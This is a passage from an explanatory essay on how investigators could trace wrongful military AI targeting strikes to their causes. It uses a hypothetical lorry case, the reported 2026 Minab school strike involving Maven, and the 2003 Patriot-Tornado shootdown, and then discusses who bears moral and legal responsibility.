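Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss, then choosing explanations that provide that information. A heat map may help analysts who tend to overlook rails, but if they tend to overlook that a database entry is eight years old, displaying the date in large type would probably help more.

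### Fewer mistakes or a readable system?

Making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy, even when the explanations are useful. In *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), Kwik and Van Engers argue that the law of armed conflict sets a minimum for both qualities, and that a state choosing between systems that meet both minimums should put performance first. According to a 2024 summary by the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, they base this on existing principles such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the duty to minimise risk to civilians. Explainability matters legally because a court may regard an error by an unexplainable system as unforeseeable, which makes it harder to hold the user accountable.

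Suppose an army has to choose between two systems for a region with 1,000 lorries, 20 of which carry launchers:

| | Opaque network | Readable rules |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 19 | 17 |
| Launchers missed | 1 | 3 |
| Civilian lorries flagged | 12 | 25 |

If both systems meet both minimums, the army should choose the opaque network. If the network falls below the minimum for explainability, the army must not use it, even though the readable rules flag 13 more civilian lorries. If the rules also fall below the minimum for performance, the army must not use either system. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on where the minimums are set, and Kwik and Van Engers offer qualitative guidelines, not figures. Supporters of a strict requirement have to accept that it will sometimes lead an army to choose the system that makes more mistakes.

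The comparison changes if analysts check each recommendation. If they catch 6 of the network's 12 false alarms, they would have to catch at least 20 of the readable system's 25 to leave fewer civilian lorries on the list. Their catch rate would have to rise from half to four-fifths, and the experiments on explanations give little reason to expect such a large improvement. With an autonomous weapon, nobody checks each target, so the figures in the table apply unchanged.

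Explainability doesn't always reduce accuracy. An army can add an explanation tool to a finished classifier without changing any of the classifier's scores, though this takes money and perhaps time. The risk to accuracy arises when designers replace a neural network with a simpler model that people can read, and a loss is more likely with images than with tables of records.

Explaining one mistake can help prevent others, although some opponents of explanation requirements argue that accuracy saves lives while an explanation only helps people understand a death after it has happened. If the network's 12 false alarms all come from sandy tracks, an explanation of the first could lead the army to withdraw the system from such places before the other 11 occur. Without one, officers might attribute each false alarm to bad luck. Because many machines may share the same software, explaining one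 machine's mistake can be much more useful than explaining a single dog's.

### If the enemy understands the weapon too

If a weapon's makers can explain how it works, an enemy may be able to predict what it will do. For example, enemy crews will cover their launch rails if they learn that the weapon's classifier relies on them. Some defences against attempts to deceive AI also work well only while the attacker doesn't know about them. Opponents of strict requirements therefore argue that it may be safer not to produce explanations at all, because an enemy could steal them.

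Test results can help an enemy predict a weapon's behavior, just as explanations can. A report that the classifier misses launchers in snow is as useful to an enemy as any explanation. Armies still have good reason to test, so they restrict who can read the results. They can restrict access to explanations in the same way, so that their own crews can predict how a weapon will behave without helping the enemy do so.

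Not knowing a classifier's weaknesses also does little to protect an army, because an enemy can find them by leaving decoys in various positions and seeing which ones draw fire. The enemy might learn that the classifier relies on tarpaulins, for example, while the army that owns the weapon remains unaware of it. Cryptographers have long designed ciphers to stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about them except the key. The comparison is imperfect because an image classifier has no equivalent of a key, but an army that knows its system's weaknesses can at least try to repair them before an enemy exploits them.

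The risk is greater for explanations displayed near the front, where an enemy might capture the equipment. An army could keep the detailed explanations in a guarded laboratory and give operators in the field a short warning, such as "this score depends mainly on the background". Operators would lose some detail, but perhaps little that they would have time to use.

### Before the strike and after it

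Before a strike, a commander mainly needs to know where a system fails. Tests can show this for conditions the testers thought of, and experienced handlers can add cases the testers missed. A general explanation is most useful in conditions that neither the tests nor the handlers' experience covers, such as when an army moves to a new region and has to guess which of the old test results still apply. Good tests and training may be enough for missile defence over open sea, because operators there also learn quickly whether a shot was right.

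An explanation of a single target has a narrower use. It helps the operator of a decision-support system if she has doubts, has time to read it, and cannot resolve them by looking again.

After a wrongful strike, test results and familiarity are much less useful. Neither an error rate nor an operator's report that the system had seemed to be working normally explains why it chose a particular lorry. If someone has kept the records, engineers can rerun the software with one thing about the situation changed to see whether it makes the same choice. Investigators can't do this with a dog that attacked the wrong person, though they can question its handler and examine how it was trained.

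## How would investigators trace a wrongful killing to its cause?

Investigators may first have to establish whose weapon killed the victims. When missiles hit a school in the southern Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, the Trump administration initially blamed Iranian forces. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not possess. With that settled, investigators can ask why the attacker's people and software chose the target. They would do best to work in this order:

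1. Secure the records as they stood on the night. Investigators copy the sensor images, the database entries, the software version, the threshold, the contents of the operator's screen, and the orders and messages around the strike. They have to be quick, because someone may correct a wrong entry, and the database will then no longer show what the system had to work with.
2. Replay the system unchanged. An engineer runs the stored software on the stored inputs. If the log gives a score of 0.90 and she gets 0.62, an input or a setting is missing, and any further experiment would be about a situation that never occurred.
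3. Alter one element at a time. She corrects a record, say, or hides part of a picture, to find out which changes would have kept the target off the list.
4. Compare the strike with the tests that the army ran before it used the system. The tests may not have covered the conditions on the night, or the system may be making more mistakes in service than it made in trials.
5. Examine the human steps: who made and checked the entries, who approved the strike, what they saw, how long they had, and what orders they were under.

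Investigators judge people's decisions last because they can't tell what an officer should have noticed until they know what was on her screen. But they should take everyone's statement on the first day, because an officer who has heard the replay results may remember doubts she never had. They should then set the statements aside, since the experiments Kovite describes suggest that people sincerely give wrong reasons for their choices.

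An investigator can't rerun a person's decision exactly, but she can give the same file and time limit to 20 officers who know nothing about the strike, mixing it with 30 other files so that they can't guess which one matters. If 17 of them approve the attack, most trained people would have made the same mistake, and the fault probably lies in the file or the time limit. If only 3 approve it, she has reason to look harder at the officer who approved the real strike.

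### Nine possible faults

| Fault | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Stale source record | Correcting the record takes the target off the list; other offices, or people living nearby, had newer information |
| Bad training data | The inputs were right, but the score depends on something irrelevant, such as sand, that was also common in the training pictures |
| Conditions outside those tested | The trials covered no comparable weather, terrain or objects, and new tests in those conditions go badly |
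| Badly set threshold | The score is above the threshold in use but below the one that the trials supported |
| Misleading display | The stored file contains a date, a warning or a rival category that the operator's screen left out |
| Skipped check | The rules required a second look, there was time for one, and the log shows none |
| Commander's choice of use or tempo | Orders sent the system where its documents advised against using it, or set a pace that left no time for checks |
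| Enemy deception | The inputs were recent and accurately recorded, but the enemy had faked what the sensors picked up |
| Error within the accepted rate | Investigators have excluded the other eight, and mistakes are no more frequent than in the trials |

Several of these can occur in one strike, and some are easy to confuse. Bad training data and untested conditions both cause a classifier to misread pictures that a person would read correctly. Testing the classifier on new pictures can help investigators tell the two apart. If the lorry classifier relies on sand, it will also mislabel civilian lorries that engineers photograph in the desert where it passed its trials. If it labels those correctly but fails in fog, the trials were too narrow.

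Weather can greatly affect a system's accuracy. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Maven has changed since then, but an investigator with figures like these would check the weather early. She would also ask whether the commander had seen the figures, because using a system in fog despite knowing it is usually wrong there is a deliberate choice.

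An analyst who skips a check may not have had time to do it. Suppose two analysts work a 12-hour shift, each target needs a ten-minute check, and their orders are to process 200 targets. Even without breaks, they can check only 144. At least 56 targets will go unchecked whoever is on duty, so missing checks in the log are evidence about the orders as much as about the analysts.

Deception often makes a system miss real targets. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of them because the rest are camouflaged. Deception can also get civilians killed. If launcher crews disguise their vehicles as hay lorries, real hay lorries become suspicious. If they leave a switched-on phone beside a barn, the army will record a real signal that wrongly suggests a crew is there. Checking the record for errors won't expose the trick, because the signal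 was recorded accurately. Investigators would need a prisoner's account, the phone itself, or a pattern of similar phones beside other barns.

Investigators have to consider the accepted error rate last because it could explain any single mistake. If an army accepts that 6% of target nominations will be wrong, an official can always say that a wrongful killing came from one of the 6%.

### The lorry that scored 0.90

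Take the decision-support system that rates the lorry on its silhouette, its location and nearby radio signals. It gives the lorry 0.90, the threshold is 0.70, an officer approves the strike, and the missile kills a farmer and his son. Neighbours tell investigators that soldiers left the area six years ago. The engineer first reruns the stored system unchanged and gets 0.90, as logged. Then she makes changes:

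| Change | Score | Still on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Yes |
| Location record corrected to "not a military area" | 0.35 | No |
| Silhouette match removed | 0.60 | No |
| Radio signals removed | 0.80 | Yes |
| Previous version of the software | 0.88 | Yes |

Correcting the location would have spared the lorry, but so would removing the silhouette match. An element counts as the fault only if it was wrong and correcting it would bring the score down to the threshold or below. The investigators look at the stored frame and find that the hay rack under the tarpaulin does have the outline of a launcher. The classifier's only task was to compare outlines, and it did so correctly. The engineers had allowed for lookalikes, since a silhouette match scores 0.30 by itself and 0.35 with radio signals. The location record was false, so the cause of the nomination is the record and not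 the classifier.

The earlier breakdown, which attributed nearly 60% of the rise in the score to the location, would have led investigators to the right record. They could not have learned from it that the record was false, or that the lorry would have dropped off the list without that record. If the lorry had been a flatbed that looked nothing like a launcher, there would have been two faults, and correcting either one would have prevented the strike.

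Testing one change at a time can also mislead investigators. In the second system described earlier, which divides the credit identically, correcting the location lowers the score only to 0.72. Suppose the radio reading was also wrong, because it came from the farmer's walkie-talkie. Correcting that alone gives 0.82. Each error looks harmless on its own, but correcting both lowers the score to 0.45. Engineers therefore have to test pairs of changes before they rule out any element as a cause. With 12 elements there are 66 pairs, which is little work for an investigation.

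Investigators would next compare the system's errors in service with its test results. In the army's trials, 24 of 400 nominations were wrong, or 6%. In three months of service, staff were able to check 150 nominations against later video, and 21 were wrong, or 14%. At the trial rate, about 9 would have been wrong, and the chance of 21 or more is less than one in a thousand. The farmer's death therefore can't be put down to the accepted error rate. Of the 21 wrong nominations, 13 relied on location records more than five years old. The trials had never included such records because they were run on a freshly surveyed training area.

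The threshold was not the cause either, because the lorry would have stayed on the list at any setting below 0.90. The investigators learn that an intelligence office listed the area eight years ago but had stopped the required yearly reviews. The officer's screen showed "inside listed military area" without a date, and she had 40 seconds. The outdated record explains why the lorry was on the list, and the missing date helps explain why she didn't question it.

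Before writing this up, the investigators should rerun the other targets inside the old boundary with the location corrected. If 11 of the 31 fall to 0.70 or below, somebody needs to stop the strikes on those 11 the same day.

### The school in Minab

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into Minab. Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Hindustan Times, The New Indian Express and Zee News relayed Bloomberg's account, so their agreement adds little evidence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that also seems to draw on Bloomberg. The main independent evidence is the press reporting from March, the physical remains, and a United Nations inquiry.

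Even the number of people killed in the Minab school strike is uncertain. Bloomberg counts more than 150, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the toll that Minab's prosecutor announced in April as 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175. Most press reports describe a girls' school, but 73 of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count were boys.

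#### How the building stayed on the list

The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the main American target database, still labelled the building a legitimate military target because of that history, although the school by then had its own fence, playgrounds and brightly painted walls. An analyst noted the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the database.

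According to The Decoder, that database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, several years after the fence and the playgrounds appeared. Even this old imagery should therefore have shown a playground, and comparing it with the database entry could have saved the school.

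Several groups of people reviewed the target: intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that, according to the officials, confidence in the military label stayed high from one stage to the next. Successive reviews are a strong safeguard only if they are independent. If five reviewers each had an even chance of catching a wrong label, and each investigated separately, the chance that all five would miss it would be

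0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

If all five relied on the same database entry, the chance would be close to 50%, however many signatures the file collected.

American doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The Decoder says it is unclear whether Central Command, which carried out the strike, vetted the target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

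#### Pace and the reliance on Maven

After negotiations with Iran collapsed, the staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, and American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Zee News reports that preparing target lists took staff hours in earlier conflicts, and that Maven reduced much of this work to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. According to the officials, nobody from that team reviewed the site.

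Some personnel at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data or for finding errors in it, and said there was no evidence against its software. Both accounts could be true, because a program can work as its maker intended but not as its users expect.

An investigator could trace the expectation by reading the contract, the training manuals and the screens that the staff used. If a manual said that Maven compared the dates of its sources, the staff had a reason to rely on it. If none of these said so, the staff had assumed a check that nobody was doing. The checking tools that Palantir added after the strike have already found some anomalies, a person familiar with them told Bloomberg. This suggests that such a check was feasible, though perhaps not in time for February.

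No public account establishes whether Maven put the school on the list or only carried an existing entry forward. A replay could help if investigators use the February version of the software and a copy of the database from the day before the strike. The updated version might detect the school, but that would show only that the new tools work.

Investigators would learn more from rerunning the case with the wrong label in place and only the analyst's 2019 note added than from changing the label to "school", since nobody doubts that a correctly labelled school would have come off the list. If the software or fresh reviewers noticed the conflict, the missing link between the two databases was decisive, but if neither did, connecting the databases would not have been enough to save the school.

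#### The UN mission and the American position

In September 2026 the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missiles had not strayed from the base next door. This does not mean it thought the planners knew the building was a school. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, in The Straits Times, quotes the mission as saying that the United States struck the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence".

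This finding depends on what people in the targeting chain knew. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described reviewers who were sure of the military label, and people who are sure that a building is military are not obviously aware of a substantial risk that it isn't. But planners who knew that many of their entries were old and that nobody had time to check them might have been aware of a substantial risk across the whole list. The Pentagon holds the emails, briefing notes and review log that could show which is closer to the truth.

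According to the mission's account, but not the others, the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is compatible with a stale label, since planners might have thought they knew both what the building was and who was in it. But investigators would have a second record to trace, and would have to establish who reported the commander, when, and whether the report referred to the school or to the base beside it. The report might have been deliberate misinformation or an ordinary mistake.

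The American government has not directly accepted responsibility. In June, Trump said "nobody" had purposefully attacked a girls' school. That doesn't contradict the UN mission, because an attack can be reckless without being deliberate. In response to the mission's report, the White House said only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the council. Yet the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry had found in March that American forces were probably responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying the Washington Post's report, said the probable reason was an intelligence error on the target list.

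### What an explanation would have exposed

If Maven did score the building, a feature attribution would probably have shown that the score depended mostly on the entry classing the building as military. That explanation would have been faithful, and it might have led a careful reviewer to ask when anyone last checked the entry. But all the reviewers apparently believed the entry, and to them the explanation would have looked like a good reason to attack. They needed the date of the entry, the name of the office responsible for it and a link to the 2019 note, which come from traceability.

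Investigators need an explanation of the model when the records are in perfect order, as they may be if the classifier relies on sand to recognise lorries. They also need one when an enemy has worked out which shapes the classifier responds to, and for many failures in untested conditions.

Logs, timestamps and a copy of the operator's screen can reveal a lowered threshold, a skipped check or an order that set an impossible pace. Explanations of the model don't help find any of these. Both kinds of evidence help find a stale record. In the case of the farmer's lorry, the explanation pointed to the location, and the entry's history showed that the location was wrong.

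Replaying a system's run with one thing changed produces a counterfactual explanation, but investigators need the stored inputs and the stored version of the system to do it. An army that keeps good records can still work out an explanation a year later, but it can't recover overwritten records from an explanation alone.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

British investigators had an easier system to examine after an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members. The aircraft was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence published the board of inquiry's findings in May 2004.

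The Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile by comparing its flight with written criteria. Because the criteria were written down, the board could read them and see that they were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the battery only needed to recognise the ones Iraq might have, and a returning jet fitted them too.

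Besides examining the rule, the board found that the Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. Their training had focused on general threats, not on spotting false alarms, and they had about a minute to decide. The board listed all of these as contributing causes.

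The Patriot's classification rule was fully explainable, but this didn't protect the Tornado because nobody had told the Patriot's crew what the rule would misclassify as a missile. Being able to examine the rule did help the board recommend tighter criteria. If a neural network had made the classification, the board would have had to infer equivalent criteria by experiment, but it would still have found the missing equipment and poor training in the same way.

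### Who may see the records

The made-up case of the farmer was easy partly because the investigators could see everything. Most people who want to know why a real strike happened can see very little.

Officials told Bloomberg in October that the Minab inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, and that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing and that it had no updates. On 22 November there was still no official explanation of the cause, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which summarises an article in The Atlantic.

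Members of Congress have not had much more success than the public in getting information. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the lawmakers' demand for the findings, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike.

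The House Armed Services Committee has since put a provision in its annual defence bill that would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks to compel its release. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days begin only when the Pentagon declares the report complete. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to postpone.

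The families in Minab have not received even an official statement of the cause. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March, and their families have been told more. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages, which the Army has not published. In November a general briefed at least three of the families individually, and one briefing lasted about three hours. Several relatives were still frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability.

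It is reasonable to keep some records secret, such as explanations that would help an enemy fool a classifier or lists of sources that could get an informant killed. But the most important reported findings about Minab contain no such information. Disclosing that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and that the note never reached the target database gives away no detail of how Maven ranks targets. In the invented case, investigators could likewise tell the farmer's widow that the army was using an eight-year-old listing without mentioning silhouettes or scores. In general, faults that investigators can find from records alone are easier to disclose than faults inside a model, although they may be more embarrassing.

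The supplier may also hinder an investigation. If it owns the software, it may refuse to let outsiders examine it. It may also stop supporting the version in use at the time of the killing, or replace a component such as a language model. An army can deal with this only when it buys the system. The contract would have to let the army keep a working copy of every version it uses in an attack, rerun it without asking permission, and show it to outside experts who have promised confidentiality.

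Investigators will often need the supplier's engineers to get an old version working. But the engineers should not run the replay alone, because their employer has an interest in the result. Before the Pentagon had published anything, for instance, Palantir had said that its software was not at fault.

Investigators from abroad have the least access. The UN mission could use the remains of the missile, satellite pictures and the work of civil society organisations, and from these it concluded that outdated intelligence was the most likely explanation. To learn more, it would have needed the database entry and the review log. Turkey's statement on source code and training data at the UN talks suggests how some governments would respond to a request for such records.

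One way around this would be to let a few people see everything and report only their conclusions. An examiner with a security clearance could check the sealed record, rerun the system and publish a short statement of which element was wrong, how old it was and which office was in charge of it. Legislators could read a fuller version in private, and a court could hear the secret parts in closed session. The families would receive only the short statement and have to take the examiner's word for the rest. A family in Minab would have little reason to trust an examiner the American government had chosen alone, and the United States and Iran would probably struggle to agree on anyone else.

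## Once the cause is known, who is responsible?

Investigators traced the farmer's death to an eight-year-old listing, an intelligence office that had stopped its yearly reviews, and a screen that showed no date. His widow now knows why the lorry was on the target list, but she may still ask who is responsible. She could mean any of four things:

- Who caused the deaths?
- Who is to blame for them?
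- Who committed a crime?
- Who owes the family something, such as an apology or money?

People can cause a death without being to blame for it. The officer who approved the strike helped cause the death, as did the office that left the listing in place. The farmer also contributed, because the lorry would have scored only 0.60 without the outline of his hay rack, but nobody would blame him for carrying hay.

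Devitt (2022), who writes about teams of soldiers and AI, says a person is to blame for harm only if they did something faulty that was a significant cause of it, understood the situation, were able to intervene, and acted freely. The fault need not be deliberate. Devitt calls an action reckless if the person can foresee harm and does nothing to prevent it, and negligent if the person doesn't consider the probable harm. Someone with poor information is not to blame, unless they kept themselves from getting better information.

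On this account, the head of the intelligence office was reckless if he cancelled the reviews knowing that targeting staff still used the old entries. He was negligent if he never thought about who used them. A clerk who took over the listing last month, with no record that a review was overdue, was probably neither reckless nor negligent.

People may also have to answer for something without deserving blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats answerability as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, and holds that a good justification or excuse normally rules out blame. The officer who approved the strike must therefore explain and justify her decision. If she replies that she had 40 seconds to decide and an undated entry to rely on, she has probably excused herself, and the investigators should then talk to whoever designed the screen and set the pace.

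### From the fault to the people behind it

Replaying the software can identify a faulty record or setting, but it can't show who knew about the fault or could have corrected it. Investigators need emails, orders, budgets and test reports to find that out.

| Fault | Who may have to answer | What investigators still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Stale source record | The office that owned the entry; whoever stopped the reviews | Whether they knew that targeting staff used old entries, and whether they had the staff to check them |
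| Bad training data | Developers; officials who accepted the system | Whether anyone had noticed the pattern, and whether competent testers would have |
| Conditions outside those tested | Testers; the commander who used the system there | Whether the test report stated its limits, and whether the commander received it |
| Badly set threshold | Whoever set it, and whoever approved the setting | Which trial results they had seen, and whether they were under orders to find more targets |
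| Misleading display | Designers; officials who approved the screen | Whether operators had complained, and whether they could open the full file |
| Skipped check | The operator; her supervisor | Whether there was time, and whether the unit routinely skipped it |
| Commander's choice of use or tempo | The commander; superiors who demanded the pace | What warnings they had received, and what alternatives they had |
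| Enemy deception | The enemy; the attacker's own intelligence staff | Whether earlier tricks of the same kind had come to light |
| Error within the accepted rate | Whoever accepted the rate | Whether a lower rate was feasible |

The search for who is responsible often leads up the chain of command. The head of the intelligence office may produce an email in which he asked for more reviewers and warned that old entries would put the wrong buildings on the list. A superior who read the email and refused the request knew about the danger and had the power to reduce it. Investigators can stop when they reach people who had no reason to know about the problem or no power to change it.

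Warnings matter in the same way when the training data was bad. If the developers wrote in the manual that the classifier's scores depended on sand, a commander who read it and still used the classifier on sandy farm tracks is responsible for that choice. If the purchasing office never passed the manual on, the commander has an excuse, and the office has to explain why it didn't. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn’t me!* describes a harder civilian case. The developers of recruitment software tested it for bias and found none, and the employer relied on an independent certificate. The software still discriminated against people with a rare combination of characteristics, and the institute finds it difficult to hold the developers or the employer responsible even indirectly.

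Enemy crews who disguise launchers as hay lorries share responsibility for attacks on real hay lorries. West (2024) notes in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that humanitarian law requires the warring parties to distinguish themselves from civilians. The enemy's deception doesn't automatically excuse the attacker. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) count unrepresentative training data, unfamiliar surroundings and deliberate attempts to fool the software among the weaknesses that users can readily foresee and so have to address. One planted phone might fool a careful army, but an army that has found ten should be suspicious of phone signals beside barns.

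Blame also tends to fall on whoever was closest to the accident. Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems), cites studies of air crashes that found investigators and the public still blamed pilots after automated systems had taken over much of the flying. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where someone is formally responsible but has no real authority to intervene. The officer with 40 seconds had the authority to refuse. But if her superiors would have punished her for refusing targets without a specific reason, that authority was of little use, because the screen did not show the date that would have given her one.

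Devitt also uses a distinction from Neta Crawford's work on the killing of civilians in war. Crawford separates genuine accidents from systemic harm, which results from an institution's rules, procedures and training, and from deaths that armed forces foresee and accept as militarily necessary. She thinks armed forces often misclassify systemic harm as accidental, or attribute it to a few bad soldiers. The farmer's death was systemic in this sense. Most of the wrong nominations that investigators found relied on old location records, so replacing the officer would not have prevented the next wrong nomination.

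### How much of the decision was the operator's?

Governments often respond to worries about responsibility by promising that a human will approve each attack. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much difference the human makes:

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Y is the machine's classification of an object as a target or not, and Z is whether an attack on the object followed. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before Y is known, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The share is 0 if Y determines Z and 1 if Y provides no information about Z.

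If a system recommends a strike in half of all cases, and the operator departs equally often from "strike" and "don't strike", the total uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. For an operator who follows the advice 98% of the time, the share is

−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14.

For an operator who follows it 80% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.72. A rule that a human must approve every strike treats the two operators alike. Douer and Meyer conclude that such rules can mislead, because the human's share of responsibility is often low even when the human performs major functions.

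Douer and Meyer distinguish the share from moral and legal responsibility, and it doesn't measure blame. The formula doesn't account for whether an attack was right. An operator who ignores the screen and tosses a coin has a share of 1, while one who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends has a share of 0, because the machine's output still predicts her choice perfectly. A careful analyst who checks every recommendation and finds 98% of them sound has a share of 0.14, but so does a bored one who approves whatever appears and presses the wrong key 2% of the time. To tell them apart, investigators would have to know how many of the wrong recommendations each rejected.

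The share is also an average over many decisions, so an operator with a share of 0.14 might have spent an hour on the one strike that killed the farmer. Designers can use the share to compare systems before anyone builds them, but it assumes that the operator knows how good the machine is and that conditions don't change.

Douer and Meyer describe an older measure for a single past event. It sets a person's causal responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made that person's choice decisive. The farmer would have lived if the office had corrected its listing or if the officer had refused, so N is 0 for both and each scores 1. In the second version of the system, where the lorry stayed on the list unless somebody corrected both the listing and the radio reading, N is 1 for each error and the people behind them score 1/2. This measure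 fits the facts of a particular strike better, but it still gives the officer and the office the same score, although only the office could have known how old the listing was.

### Can an explanation tool close the gap?

Current explanation tools may not close a responsibility gap, even if the gap arises because people cannot foresee what software will do. These tools provide only some kinds of understanding, which may be the wrong kinds for deciding who is responsible.

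Timing is one difficulty. An explanation that engineers produce after a strike may show that the score depended on sand, but it can't change what the officer knew when she approved the attack. It can only help identify people who were already responsible. An explanation on her screen could have changed what she knew, but only if she had time to read it. The commander of an autonomous weapon acts before there is a particular target, so an account of one past decision gives only hints about what the weapon will do.

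An explanation may arrive in time and still leave out what the officer needs, as heat maps and Shapley values often do. A false explanation is worse. If the tool highlights launch rails when the score was based on the sand, the officer has a better excuse than if she had seen no explanation, and the person who approved the tool is responsible for misleading her.

Armies would therefore need different techniques for different people, and for some purposes researchers may have to invent methods that don't yet exist.

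Philosophers also disagree about whether these tools provide a system's reasons. Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that they do not. If Graff is right, an officer who reads that the location raised the score by 0.475 learns something about the software but does not yet have a reason for the attack. This matters less when she can check the location herself, because "soldiers are living there" is a reason no matter what drew her attention to it.

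Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher of technology, considers explainability neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, which quotes him, replies that with decision-support systems, avoiding a gap often depends on whether the human can understand why the system made its recommendation. Both views are partly right, since investigators can trace a lapsed review from the records alone but may need an explanation to trace bad training data. Even a perfect explanation isn't sufficient, because an officer who understands why the system recommended a strike but has no power to stop it is not in control.

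### When an explanation points at the wrong person

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, warn that explanations can make responsibility harder to assign. They are concerned with tools that explain a decision after the system has made it, in fields such as hiring and medicine. Their argument has three steps:

1. On one philosophical account, to blame someone is to respond to the reasons behind what they did. A system that appears to give reasons can therefore look like something that deserves blame, which draws attention away from its developers.
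2. Explanations also give the people who are subject to the decision a false impression of control. If a rejected applicant learns what would have changed the result, it can seem that she should have done it.
3. Developers could exploit both mistakes by using the algorithm, or the people it judged, as scapegoats.

In the replay of the farmer's case, for example, the statement "Without the outline of the hay rack, the lorry would not have been a target" is true, but it makes it sound as if the farmer could have saved himself. He had no idea that software was comparing his lorry with rocket launchers.

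Lima and colleagues mainly worry about blame shifting to the machine and to the people it judges. In war, blame could just as easily shift to the operator. An army could point out that the screen displayed an explanation and that the officer approved the strike anyway, even if she could not have read the explanation in 40 seconds. Devitt expects society to punish operators after such incidents while those who built and deployed the system face little accountability.

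The evidence for the shift is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed algorithms for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, but they don't claim that explanations alone produce blame. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites research by Noh, which found that ordinary people spread responsibility across the humans and machines involved, so they may not blame only the machine. Trained investigators should also be harder to mislead than the public.

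Lima and colleagues still think responsible use of such systems requires explainability, but they prefer models that people can read from the start, and strict regulation that keeps developers from escaping responsibility. Investigators could also avoid the problem by reporting who, if anyone, had a duty to make each change that would have prevented the strike. The farmer had no duty to avoid looking like a rocket launcher, but the intelligence office had a duty to review its listing.

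### Too many people to answer

Duties of this kind are central to the theory in Kiener's *AI and Responsibility*, on which AI makes too many people responsible instead of too few. Kiener holds that a person who causes a harm is morally answerable for it if they already had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. His example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a driver who takes every precaution but runs over a child through bad luck. Anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents, so the driver has to answer to the parents.

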